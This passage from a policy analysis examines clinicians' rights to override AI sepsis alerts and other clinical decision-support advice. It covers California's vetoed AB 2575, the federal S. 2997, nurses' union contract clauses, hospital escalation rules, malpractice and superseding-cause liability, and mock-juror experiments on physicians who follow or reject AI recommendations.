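Hospitals could also word their policies to avoid AB 2575. Under the enrolled text, a rule requiring workers to defer to the software's output does not count against them, which seems to cover the rule Beebe describes. But workers must still follow the employer's other written policies, so a hospital could rewrite its protocol to require fluids for any patient with certain vital signs and never mention the software. A nurse who refused to give the fluids would be breaking an ordinary clinical policy, even if she looked at the protocol only because of an alert.

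### Would they shield a clinician who harms a patient?

The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* states that the bill would have barred hospitals from taking adverse action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". A coalition letter of 18 August, the association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), describes an "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision. It also warns that hospitals would face liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline.

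The claim about adverse action fits the federal bill fairly well. Suppose the woman in the sepsis case has old, stable heart failure, a condition for which much of the evidence supports giving the full volume. The physician withholds the fluid and the patient dies. S. 2997 protects the physician's job if she judged the override appropriate for the patient and acted within her scope of practice. The bill does not require her judgement to be reasonable. The family could sue her and a licensing board could discipline her, but her hospital could not suspend her or withdraw her admitting privileges for that decision. The hospital might argue that it was punishing her for something else, such as failing to check on the patient afterwards, but it would need strong evidence.

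AB 2575 is different because workers must still meet the standard of care. The hospital could suspend the same physician on the ground that no competent colleague would have withheld the fluid. It could also review every override, since the bill restricts punishment but does not prohibit supervision. The enrolled text does not expressly give workers authority to override, let alone unrestrained authority. The coalition's letter overstates the bill on these points, and the standard-of-care clause was already in the June text, two months before the letter.

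The hospitals still have a real concern, because the override and the alleged error can be the same act. When a physician rejects the recommendation and the patient dies for lack of fluid, there may be no other conduct to discipline. If the hospital disciplined her for substandard care, she would say the real reason was the override. The hospital could face an investigation even if it was right. Meanwhile, the Labor Commissioner could order temporary relief to maintain the status quo, which might keep a physician on duty when her own hospital thinks she is dangerous. S. 2997 carries a similar risk, since a court could reinstate her before deciding the case.

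The August amendments reduced this risk but also weakened the protection. They let the Commissioner consider evidence that the employer acted for another reason, including the clinician's alleged failure to meet the standard of care, without deciding whether the failure occurred. A hospital that sincerely but wrongly believed an override was careless would therefore have a good chance of defeating the complaint. This gap is serious because many hospitals that punish a sound override will believe it was a mistake.

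The coalition also objected to the cost of the disclosure rules. It argued that compliance costs the same whatever the size of the organisation, so clinics that serve poorer patients would suffer most. It also argued that owners of older software would have to fill in categories that do not apply to that software. The letter includes no cost estimate. Legislators removed the information right ten days after the letter's date, so this objection does not apply to the bill that Newsom received.

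### The veto and the choice of enforcer

Nonalgorithmic reports that Newsom's veto message objected to the role of the Labor Commissioner, whose office enforces California's employment laws. Newsom said the ban on retaliation would leave the Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards that are outside the office's expertise. The message does not discuss the clause on developers' and hospitals' liability. The bill had passed with the votes of 21 senators and 51 Assembly members, fewer than the 27 and 54 needed to overturn the veto. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the labour federation that co-sponsored the bill, said in a statement quoted by Johnson: "We still have work to do, especially to regulate AI in healthcare".

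The enrolled bill did not require the Commissioner to decide whether a worker met a clinical duty, and a ruling on retaliation would not have bound a court or a licensing board. These terms addressed the governor's objection on paper, but it is hard to judge a hospital's motive without some view of the medicine. For example, if a hospital suspended Hart for refusing to give the fluid and called his refusal substandard care, an investigator who knew that failing kidneys cannot clear fluid would suspect a pretext. Without that knowledge, the investigator might well believe the hospital.

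The investigator could assess some evidence of motive without medical training, such as whether the hospital had complained before about the nurse's override rate, or whether it had punished colleagues who followed the software and had equally bad results. This evidence could settle many cases, but probably not those where a single override went badly and both sides sincerely disagree about why.

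S. 2997 mostly avoids the governor's objection by making the clinician's own judgement the test. The Department of Labor would need to determine whether the clinician believed the override was appropriate and whether it was within her scope of practice, which is easier than determining whether she was right. But the same test allows the bill to protect a careless override. Adding a standard of care would address the hospitals' objection but raise the governor's, because someone would have to apply the standard. Requiring the clinician's belief to be reasonable, as is common in whistleblower law, would be a compromise, though the enforcer would still need some medical advice.

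A licensing board would have the expertise that the Commissioner lacks, since boards already decide whether their licensees met the standard of care. But boards mainly have power over the people they license, and a board that agreed with a nurse could not normally make a hospital reinstate her or pay her lost wages. Complaining would also be risky, because a physician who asked the medical board to confirm that her override was sound would be submitting her decision to the body that can take away her licence.

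Peer review, in which a hospital's clinicians examine a colleague's care, has the expertise too, and it can work faster. But if it were used to enforce the right to override, the inquiry would take place inside the hospital accused of retaliation, and some of the reviewers may have helped choose the software. Peer review also usually deals with physicians, while much of the demand for these bills comes from nurses. Under S. 2997, the reviewers might not be allowed to see the override log.

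Dividing the work between the Labor Commissioner and clinical experts looks more promising. The commissioner could decide why the hospital acted and order any remedy, but would first send disputed clinical questions to a licensing board or a panel of outside clinicians. These reviewers would say only whether a competent professional could have made the same decision, and their answer could not be used to discipline the clinician. This would meet the objection stated in the veto and still let hospitals respond to overrides that no competent professional would have made. Courts already do something similar when they hear expert witnesses in malpractice cases, and S. 2997 would let clinicians go straight to court. Either route takes time, so legislators would still have to decide whether the clinician keeps treating patients while the case is open.

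## What do union contracts and hospital rules add?

Even without a new statute, unionized nurses can often challenge being punished for rejecting AI advice. Their contracts usually bar the employer from disciplining them without "just cause" and let the union take a disputed punishment to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whose ruling binds both sides. Some recent contracts also have a clause about AI.

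One of the most detailed union contracts is between the University of California and the California Nurses Association, and runs from 22 November 2025 to 2 January 2030 (University of California, 2026). National Nurses United, the association's national union, says it covers 25,000 nurses at 19 of the university's medical centres and other facilities. They include the nurses at UC Davis Medical Center, where Melissa Beebe objected to a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia.

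### How a grievance protects an override

Suppose a nurse at one of these hospitals declines to give 2.1 litres of fluid to the woman with heart failure, and the nurse's manager suspends her for three shifts without pay. The nurse has two arguments against the suspension. Article 42 of the contract provides that "The use of technology shall not limit the Nurse's exercise of clinical judgment", and this covers carrying out care as well as assessing patients and planning treatment. Under Article 26, the university needs just cause to discipline a nurse who has finished her probation.

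Article 26 doesn't define just cause. Arbitrators usually ask whether the employee knew the rule, whether the rule was reasonable, whether the employer investigated fairly and treated other employees the same way, and whether the penalty fits the offence. By long practice, the employer has to prove all this. In one respect, this helps the nurse more than California's vetoed AB 2575 would have, because she doesn't need to show that the override was the only reason for her suspension. If she also argued with the charge nurse and finished her notes late, the hospital must still justify the three unpaid shifts with what it can prove.

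But arbitrators tend to expect employees to obey a disputed order and complain afterwards. The usual exception is for orders that are dangerous or illegal. A nurse who saw heart failure in the record could argue that the exception covers danger to a patient, but one who simply distrusted the software would find it harder to justify refusing.

She starts her complaint, called a grievance, by talking with her supervisor. She or the union must then file it formally within 30 days of the event and name the article that the university violated. Her department answers first, then the local labour relations office, then the university president's office, though a grievance over a suspension or dismissal can skip the president's office. If she is still dissatisfied, the union can appeal to arbitration. The union and the university take turns striking names from a list of twelve arbitrators until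 one remains. The arbitrator hears witnesses under oath and must decide within 30 days of the close of the record.

Several features of this procedure weaken it:

- Only the union can appeal to arbitration. It pays half the arbitrator's fee and may drop a case it expects to lose.
- The arbitrator can restore the pay, benefits or rights that the nurse lost, but can't award anything more, as a court could under the proposed Right to Override Act.
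- The process is slow. If both sides use all the time the contract gives them, nearly six months pass between a written warning and the union's appeal to arbitration.
- Nurses on probation have no just-cause protection, and they are probably the least likely to contradict a protocol in the first place.

Under the contract, managers can also discourage overrides without review by an arbitrator. It classes oral reprimands and counselling memoranda as "corrective action", which a nurse cannot grieve. She can attach a written reply, but the memorandum stays in her file for at least two years. She can contest a later warning, but the university can use the memorandum to help justify it, because the contract allows discipline when corrective action has "proven ineffectual".

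The contract lets a hospital put a nurse it thinks is dangerous on paid leave while it investigates, a more sensible approach than the awkward one in the override bills. The leave doesn't count as discipline, and the contract limits it to the shortest period that a prompt and fair investigation needs. The hospital can therefore take her off the ward at once without first punishing her for an override that may turn out to have been right.

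The arbitrator may know no more medicine than the Labor Commissioner would have under AB 2575. The same contract provides a better-informed panel, but only for long-running staffing disputes. Each side picks a registered nurse, and the two nurses pick a neutral chair, preferably someone who knows hospital staffing. A similar panel could also hear disputes about overrides.

### Objecting without refusing

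Many nurses' unions also give their members an Assignment Despite Objection form. A nurse who thinks an assignment is unsafe tells her supervisor, carries it out anyway, and records on the form what she objected to and why. Nurses mostly use the form when they have too many patients. National Nurses United's *RNs In Motion*, a guide for the California association's members, encourages them to use it to object to technology too. It lists three reasons to file: the nurse's competency in using the system hasn't been validated, the system threatens her patient's health or safety, or it forces her to document care according to a rigid predefined model.

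The form does not permit a nurse to override anything. If Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, had filled one in and then hung the bag, his dialysis patient would still have received the fluid. A nurse who refuses needs some other protection, such as just cause or the professional duty not to harm the patient.

The form is useful for building up evidence of a repeated fault, provided somebody reads the complaints. One complaint about a sepsis alert is easy to dismiss as a nurse's mistake, but forms from six nurses about six dialysis patients suggest that the alert ignores kidney failure. A bargaining proposal that the Teamsters drafted for nurses at Corewell Health East, a group of hospitals in Michigan, would require management to give a joint committee a monthly summary of the forms and its responses, and to analyse them for patterns every quarter. This review is meant for staffing complaints,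 but it would also suit complaints about software.

At the University of California, a committee of nurses can take such complaints to the hospital's chief nursing officer, who must reply to written recommendations within 30 days. The contract bans reprisals against any nurse for "bringing forward nursing practice concerns to management". This protects a nurse who reports that an alert is unreliable, but less clearly protects her if she acts on that opinion and withholds the treatment.

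### What the AI clauses promise

Unions bargained over workplace technology long before AI. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, collected American examples going back to the 1940s, including some that let a union block new machinery. The most common union right she found was advance notice of a change. Recent health care clauses range from a seat on a committee to a right to reject a particular recommendation. The table is ordered roughly from least to most helpful for a nurse who disagrees with the software while caring for a patient.

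| Contract or proposal | What it gives workers | Known from |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente, 2025 | Consultation through a joint task force | Contract text |
| HCA Healthcare, 17 hospitals, 2024 | A say in how the company introduces new technology | Union's summary |
| Northwell's South Shore University Hospital | Review of AI tools before deployment | Union's summary |
| Mission Hospital, 2024 | No AI without the union's approval | Union's summary |
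| University of California, 2025 | Technology may not limit a nurse's clinical judgement | Contract text |
| New York private hospitals, 2026 | A nurse who disagrees with AI may use her own judgement | Summaries by the union and a critic |
| Corewell Health East, proposed | An express right to override without retaliation | Union's proposal, not an agreed contract |

Kaiser's agreement is with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's nurses, technicians and other staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) watched the negotiations over AI and reprint the resulting agreement in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. It creates a task force of five union and five management members to share information about planned tools, discuss concerns and make recommendations. It also encourages Kaiser's more than 3,500 teams of frontline staff and managers to propose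 uses for AI. The unions wanted a role from the moment anyone defined a problem that AI might solve. Management doubted this was feasible, citing confidentiality and the many places in the company where people make technology decisions.

The Kaiser agreement contains little that would help a nurse who has just rejected an AI recommendation. It states that technology shall complement clinical judgement with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but does not specify who decides when intervention is appropriate. Kaiser must tell the unions about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, which might include a system that counts overrides, but the agreement doesn't forbid counting them. Disputes over this duty to notify are handled under the local contracts. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement contains less about guardrails for employees, and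 suggest that this may be because local contracts cover them. A Kaiser nurse disciplined for an override would therefore need to look mainly to her local contract.

The wording of the 2024 HCA contracts is harder to judge. According to Becker's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*, National Nurses United announced that nurses in six states would "have a say" in introducing technology such as AI. That phrase could mean anything from voting on the technology to offering suggestions. HCA replied that it already works closely with its doctors and nurses to develop technology.

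The union describes a much stronger rule at HCA-owned Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports the union's statement that the hospital may not use AI without the union's approval. The hospital did not respond to the outlet's request for comment. If the union's summary is accurate, the union could have kept out a sepsis model that performed badly in testing. But a veto over the purchase does little for a nurse when a model the union approved two years earlier is wrong about her patient. Review before deployment has the same limit. Kane, the executive director of the New York State Nurses Association, says the review clause at South Shore is the first in a nurses' contract in that state.

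### What a ban on limiting judgement can do

Article 42 of the University of California's contract applies at the bedside and is firmer than California's AB 1979, under which hospitals need only take reasonable steps to let clinicians exercise their judgement. Management keeps the right to introduce new programs and equipment, and nobody can file a grievance over how it uses that right unless it breaks an express term of the contract. Because Article 42 is an express term, the union could challenge a rule that requires nurses to follow a sepsis alert, even if the hospital has not punished anyone for breaking the rule.

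The clause may change less than its wording suggests, because most of it is old. The University of California's previous contract, for July 2022 to June 2025, contained the same sentence about clinical judgement but did not mention AI. That contract was in force in June 2023, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported Beebe's account of having to follow the sepsis protocol. So although the contract barred technology from limiting nurses' judgement, at least one nurse at UC Davis believed that hospital rules limited it.

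The hospital could argue that the protocol limited Beebe and the software merely identified a patient to whom the protocol applied. Adding the words "artificial intelligence" in 2025 does not rebut this argument. A stronger rebuttal would be a sentence in the California Nurses Association's model language, printed in *RNs In Motion*, that describes technology as "intended to provide information and options for clinical decision making". A hospital that turns the software's output into an instruction would find it hard to claim that it was offering an option. The university's contract doesn't include that sentence. The model language also keeps clinicians accountable for their decisions, so nurses given the authority to decide could still be blamed for the result.

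Even if the union won, the remedy would be unclear. The arbitrator may restore "rights" that a nurse lost. The union could argue that this means striking out the rule for everyone, while the university could argue that the remedy covers only the nurse who complained.

Unions' summaries can also make a clause sound stronger than it is. National Nurses United described the new contract as guaranteeing nurses a "central role" in selecting, designing and validating technology. Under the contract, the university still makes the decision, but nurses' representatives are "entitled to participate in the selection, design, building and validation processes" and are to recommend measures to improve care.

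### New York and Michigan

*After 41 days historic nurse strike ends*, an account by the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), reports that more than 20,000 nurses at 12 hospitals have new contracts with safeguards against AI. Some of those hospitals settled without a strike, but nurses at three private hospital systems in New York City went on strike on 12 January 2026. Nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai approved their contracts a month later, while about 4,200 at NewYork-Presbyterian stayed out until the strike ended after 41 days.

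The association's announcement does not quote the AI clause. The most specific description comes from the World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposed the deal and accused the union of overselling it. The site says a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use her own clinical judgement, but nothing prevents AI from eliminating nurses' jobs. It wanted to show how little the nurses had won, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their right to use their own judgement. If its description is right, the New York clause is clearer than California's because it directly addresses disagreements between a nurse and the software. Neither summary shows whether the clause also forbids punishing nurses who override the AI. In August, nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist Hospital approved a contract that NYSNA (2026) similarly describes as protecting their clinical judgement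 from AI.

The Teamsters' proposal in Michigan states that "No RN shall be required to follow a technology-generated recommendation", and that a nurse may override one without retaliation. It doesn't require the override to be sensible. National Nurses United asks for slightly less in its statement of principles, which supports overrides only when they are within a nurse's scope of practice and "clinically appropriate". Under the Teamsters' wording, a hospital that disciplined a nurse for a careless override would have to persuade an arbitrator that it was responding to poor care, not retaliating. The Right to Override Act leaves hospitals with much the same difficulty.

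The proposal would also bar discipline based solely on software outputs, automated flags or monitoring. If the hospital relied even partly on such data, the nurse could request the records and the system's thresholds, and the hospital would have to provide them at least 14 days before any investigation or discipline. Another article requires the hospital to issue discipline within ten days of learning about an incident. Together, these deadlines would let a nurse block most discipline that relied on an override log, unless the union agreed to more time. Corewell is unlikely to accept both deadlines without changes.

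### Hospital rules

When an alert appears, a nurse depends on the hospital's own rules to decide what to do, because arbitration can restore her lost pay but comes months later. Physicians also depend on the hospital's rules, since these nurses' contracts don't cover them.

It can be hard to find out who approved a tool. During the talks at Kaiser, few of the managers present chose or bought technology, and some union negotiators wondered which person or body did. This matters because approval usually also involves deciding how sick a patient must be to trigger an alert, and whether the alert starts a protocol or only suggests one. At Corewell, according to the Teamsters' proposal, nurses already sit on sepsis committees and on councils that oversee the electronic record. Those bodies are a more promising place to fix an alert that ignores heart failure than a national task force that discusses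 AI in general.

Hospitals also differ in what they expect while a disagreement is unresolved. At Northern Light Health, a nurse whose call about a sepsis alert goes unanswered has no instruction to start fluids. Under the rule Beebe described at UC Davis, the patient gets the treatment if the call goes unanswered. Both hospitals could truthfully claim that a physician has the final say, but the results are opposite when the physician is too busy to answer.

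Neither default is safe for every patient. A better rule might have the nurse start antibiotics and blood tests at once but hold off on the large fluid volume if the patient's record shows heart failure or dialysis. It would also name the physician to call, a time limit for the answer, and a second physician in case the first doesn't respond. This sequence is called a chain of command. In Hart's case the chain stopped at the charge nurse, and a physician stepped in only by chance.

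Under the University of California's contract, a nurse who feels she lacks the competence for an assignment tells her supervisor, and the two assess it together. The supervisor must change the assignment if the assessment warrants it. If the supervisor is unavailable, a local escalation process applies. Article 42 has no similar process for a nurse who believes the software is wrong.

Some hospitals may want clinicians to record a reason for each override. A nurse who follows Northern Light's instruction to document the call records that she spoke to someone, but not necessarily what she thought. A brief reason, such as "On dialysis, cannot clear 2 litres", can protect her. It would be strong evidence in a grievance because she wrote it before anyone knew how the patient would do, and it would help a committee see which alerts fail and for whom. But if the software blocks her until she has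 typed a paragraph, it becomes a hard stop, and accepting the recommendation becomes the quickest way to get back to the patient. A sensible compromise is to let the override through and ask for the reason afterwards.

### Whether nurses can use these protections

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members between 18 January and 4 March 2024, according to ASRN's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*. Sixty per cent said they did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Healthcare Brew reports that, in the same survey, 48% said automated reports often did not match their own assessments, and 29% said they could not override the AI with their clinical judgement.

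These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The union surveyed its own members while campaigning on the issue, and nurses who had had trouble with AI may have been more likely to respond. Healthcare Brew doesn't specify whether the 29% is a share of all respondents or only of those whose hospitals use such tools. "Could not override" might mean that the screen had no button for it, that a policy forbade it, or that the nurse feared the consequences, and each needs a different remedy. Still, the survey makes it unlikely that every hospital lets its nurses freely depart from AI advice. It predates all the dated contracts in the table, so it can't show whether any of their clauses helped.

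There seems to be no published arbitration award that tests one of these AI clauses, but staffing disputes give some idea of what to expect. *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards* (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the nurses' union in New York announced an arbitration award of nearly $400,000 to nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian children's hospital who had worked short-staffed in 2023 and 2024. Union contracts can therefore cost a hospital a substantial sum. An arbitrator can count the nurses on a shift, but would be much less certain whether software "limited" a nurse's judgement, particularly if she gave in and followed the advice.

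Employers can also delay arbitration. At Brooklyn Methodist, nurses took a staffing complaint to arbitration in August 2024. Two years later, the union reported that the hospital was still using legal manoeuvres to avoid a hearing. The new contract stops the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, which should remove one cause of delay.

Staffing also affects overrides more directly. A nurse with too many patients may not have time to open the record, notice the heart failure and call a physician before she acts on an alert. The University of California's contract keeps staffing complaints out of grievance and arbitration, and its special panel hears only chronic problems. She therefore can't file a grievance or go to the panel over a single short-staffed night, even if the shortage was the reason she followed the software.

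## Who is liable when a clinician follows or rejects the advice?

A union contract can protect a clinician's job, but a patient can still sue her for following or rejecting the software's advice. In the United States, most such cases turn on negligence, which the patient must prove in four steps:

1. Duty: the defendant owed her reasonable care. The physician and nurse who treat her plainly do, but a software developer who never dealt with her may dispute it.
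2. Breach: the defendant did not take that care. For a clinician, this means falling below the standard of care.
3. Causation: the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and it was a foreseeable kind of result.
4. Harm: she suffered an injury for which the law gives compensation.

Courts traditionally judged physicians against the customary practice of their peers, but some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done, according to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Under either standard, the jury has to judge the decision about the patient's care, not the software's advice.

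### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

In the sepsis case, the advice to give 2.1 litres is right if the full volume would give the woman the better outcome, and wrong otherwise.

| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | The decision usually causes no harm, so a claim should fail | The woman may die of shock, and her family may sue the physician and hospital |
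| Advice was wrong | Fluid may fill her lungs, and she may sue the physician, hospital and developer | The decision usually causes no harm, so a claim should fail |

Nobody at the bedside knows for certain whether the advice is right, so a court should judge the physician by what she knew or ought to have known at the time. Rejecting good advice is therefore not automatically a breach. Many practitioners give less fluid to patients with heart failure, and an expert witness could testify to that. The family would also have to show that the full volume would probably have saved the woman, which is difficult because many patients die of sepsis even after receiving it.

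If the physician followed wrong advice, the alert is a poor excuse when the patient's heart failure was in her record. But if the record omitted it and she was too confused to mention it, giving the guideline volume was probably reasonable. The claim against the physician could then fail at the second step, even though the treatment hurt her. The hospital is usually liable for the negligence of clinicians it employs. It may also be negligent itself, for example if nurses had reported for months that the alert didn't account for heart failure and nobody fixed it.

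Nurses have their own standard of care. A teaching case in Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* involves a nurse whose hospital uses a sepsis tool called VitalSign. The tool scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25%. If those predictions are accurate, about three in four patients who only just reach the threshold do not have sepsis. So a nurse who examines such a patient and doubts the alert is not obviously careless. A nurse who dismisses the alert without looking at the patient would have a much weaker defence, because a one-in-four chance of sepsis is high.

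### What courts have decided

There is little case law on AI advice, so lawyers often reason by analogy. For a Stanford policy brief, Guha and Mello reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, some of them outside health care. Mello and Guha (2024) call the signals from case law "somewhat faint" in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*.

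According to HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, the court in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* relied on a licence that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans when using software to prevent heart disease. HLC cites the case to show that contract terms can help a defendant.

Lawyers are mostly extrapolating when they judge whether rejecting an AI recommendation is negligent. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) say in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that they use simulations because there are not yet enough real negligence cases involving medical AI. Most malpractice claims also settle before a jury decides them.

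Legal scholars quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* say that physicians who provide standard care are generally fairly safe from liability. They conclude that the safest legal way to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool", which means following it when it agrees with ordinary practice and ignoring it otherwise. They see this as a flaw in the law, because patients get worse care whenever the unusual advice is better.

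### When the developer blames the clinician

A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, so the defendant is not liable. A developer could use this defence against a patient hurt by wrong advice.

Suppose the developer carelessly left heart failure out of the sepsis software. The physician can see the diagnosis in the patient's record but orders the full 2.1 litres of fluid, and the patient spends two weeks on a ventilator. The patient sues the developer and the physician for $1 million. The developer argues that its software only made a recommendation, and that the physician had the record, the training and the authority to reject it. It also argues that her failure to do so was a new act of negligence that caused the injury.

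If the court accepts this, the developer pays nothing. Otherwise, the jury divides the fault. If it assigns 60% to the developer and 40% to the physician, and the law makes each pay only their own share, the developer owes $600,000 and the physician $400,000.

The developer's defence that the physician's decision broke the chain of causation is doubtful, because a later act usually breaks the chain only if it was hard to foresee, and a developer can easily foresee that busy physicians will follow the advice it sells them. The defence is stronger if the physician ignored a prominent warning not to use the tool for patients with heart failure. Even a doubtful defence may lower the settlement the patient accepts.

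Rules that give clinicians the final say can help the AI's developer avoid liability. The more clearly a law, hospital policy or software licence gives the decision to the physician, the easier it is to argue that she alone was responsible for the mistake. The developer can point to her authority to reject the advice even if she lacked the time to check it.

California has barred a different defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Civil Code section 1714.46, which began as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). In the ventilator case, neither the developer nor the physician could use this defence.

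The rule was mostly a precaution. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had won with that argument. It cited the example of Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Business groups opposing AB 316 feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The committee answered that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case and that defendants may still offer evidence to rebut it.

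Section 1714.46 also lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". A developer can still blame the physician for failing to override the AI, because that argument does not depend on the AI having acted alone.

An experiment suggests that the physician may take some of the blame that jurors would otherwise put on the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 American adults divided fault in invented accidents involving generative AI, none of them malpractice cases. About 36% gave some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% (depending on the measure) of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, some of that blame moved to the user or the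 victim. The user of a clinical tool is usually a clinician, though jurors might treat a professional differently from the users in these scenarios.

### The clause in AB 2575

California's AB 2575, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have barred defendants from arguing that a health care worker's failure to override a clinical decision support system's output was a superseding cause. The enrolled text, reproduced by GovBuddy, covers anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" such a system.

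The clause would have prevented the developer in the ventilator case from avoiding all liability on that ground, but the developer could still have asked the jury to assign 90% of the fault to the physician. It could also have disputed causation by showing that she would have ordered 2.1 litres without the alert, because the guideline suggests that volume.

Legislators narrowed the clause as the bill progressed. At first it covered AI in general as well as clinical decision support systems. Amendments that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in April limited it to those systems. The enrolled bill has two provisions that the June text in LegiScan lacks. One lets defendants show that they took reasonable precautions, such as warning the hospital clearly about the system's known risks. The other excludes malpractice suits against licensed clinicians who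 provide direct care. A physician in such a suit could still have argued that a nurse's failure to stop the infusion broke the chain of causation.

The coalition letter from the California Hospital Association warned of "perverse liability incentives" but did not explain how this clause would create them. One possible worry is that a hospital that chose good software and trained its staff well would still have to defend itself after a physician used the software carelessly. Comparative fault addresses much of that worry, since a jury could assign such a hospital no fault, but the hospital would still have to pay for its defence.

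Nguyen and colleagues suggest a different remedy for patients, which is to make those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. Under this rule, the patient can collect all her compensation from any one responsible defendant. If the physician in the ventilator case could pay only $250,000 of a $400,000 share, the patient could recover the missing $150,000 from the developer. But if courts applied the rule to everyone who used AI carelessly, the patient could also demand the developer's share from the physician.

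### How mock jurors judge an override

Tobia and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a physician treats a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times larger, and the physician either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. After excluding people who failed comprehension checks, the researchers analysed 1,356 answers.

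Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, with 1,202 American adults in the final analysis. The table shows the American participants' average rating in each study, and a higher number means less blame.

| Dose the patient received | AI advice | Tobia and colleagues | Tacconelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
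| Non-standard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Comparing physicians who gave the same dose shows the effect of the AI's advice. In the first study, a physician scored 1.22 points lower if the AI had recommended the other dose, whichever dose she gave. In the second, the gap was 0.42 points. It may have narrowed because people had become more sceptical of AI, or because the studies recruited participants through different companies.

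These results count against the theory that AI is legally safest when physicians use it only for confirmation. Participants did not judge a physician who rejected unusual advice and gave the standard dose more favourably than one who followed such advice. They were harshest on physicians who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. A physician who gives a septic patient 700 millilitres of fluid against both the guideline and the software's advice is in roughly that position, although a real jury would also hear about the patient's heart failure.

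Physicians seem to judge similarly. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 physicians at four German university hospitals. The respondents rated a physician who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public judged two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed chest abnormality. In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

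Learning about the AI's mistakes made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when they were told how often the AI wrongly reports a scan as normal. Bernstein says that people who know AI is imperfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it.

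It also matters whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's output. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), a follow-up by Bernstein's team, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% (106 of 142) when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the warning already visible, and 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

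AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* notes that 52.9% is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's version without AI. Its explanation, that jurors punish doctors who seem to rubber-stamp AI findings, cannot be right because the radiologist rejected the finding in both versions. Perhaps participants saw the first reading as a sign of care, or thought two readings made the mistake more understandable.

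### From mock jurors to verdicts

These participants read a short scenario and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, watch lawyers question them, and deliberate together. A good expert might remove most of the penalty for an override by explaining why the software was unreliable, or increase it by explaining that the software is usually reliable.

The 2023 survey experiment shows that rejecting advice lowers a physician's rating, but it doesn't show how many cases she would lose as a result. Even the physicians Americans judged most harshly averaged 4.74, above the scale's midpoint of 4.

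The stories also begin after the patient has suffered harm, and the radiology results on disagreement come from cases where the AI was right. A clinician deciding whether to override must consider how likely harm is. Suppose a physician estimates a 10% chance that the full volume will seriously harm her patient and a 4% chance that a smaller volume will. Assume that every harmed patient sues, and that juries find against 50% of physicians who followed the AI and 75% of those who rejected it, as in the brain-bleed experiment. Her chance of losing a lawsuit is then 5% if she follows the advice (10% × 50%) and 3% if she rejects it (4% × 75%).

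On these assumptions, overriding the advice is legally riskier than following it only if overriding is more than two-thirds as likely to cause harm. Tobia and colleagues similarly argue that a physician who is confident the advice would hurt the patient should reject it, despite the legal incentive to accept it.

### The log as evidence

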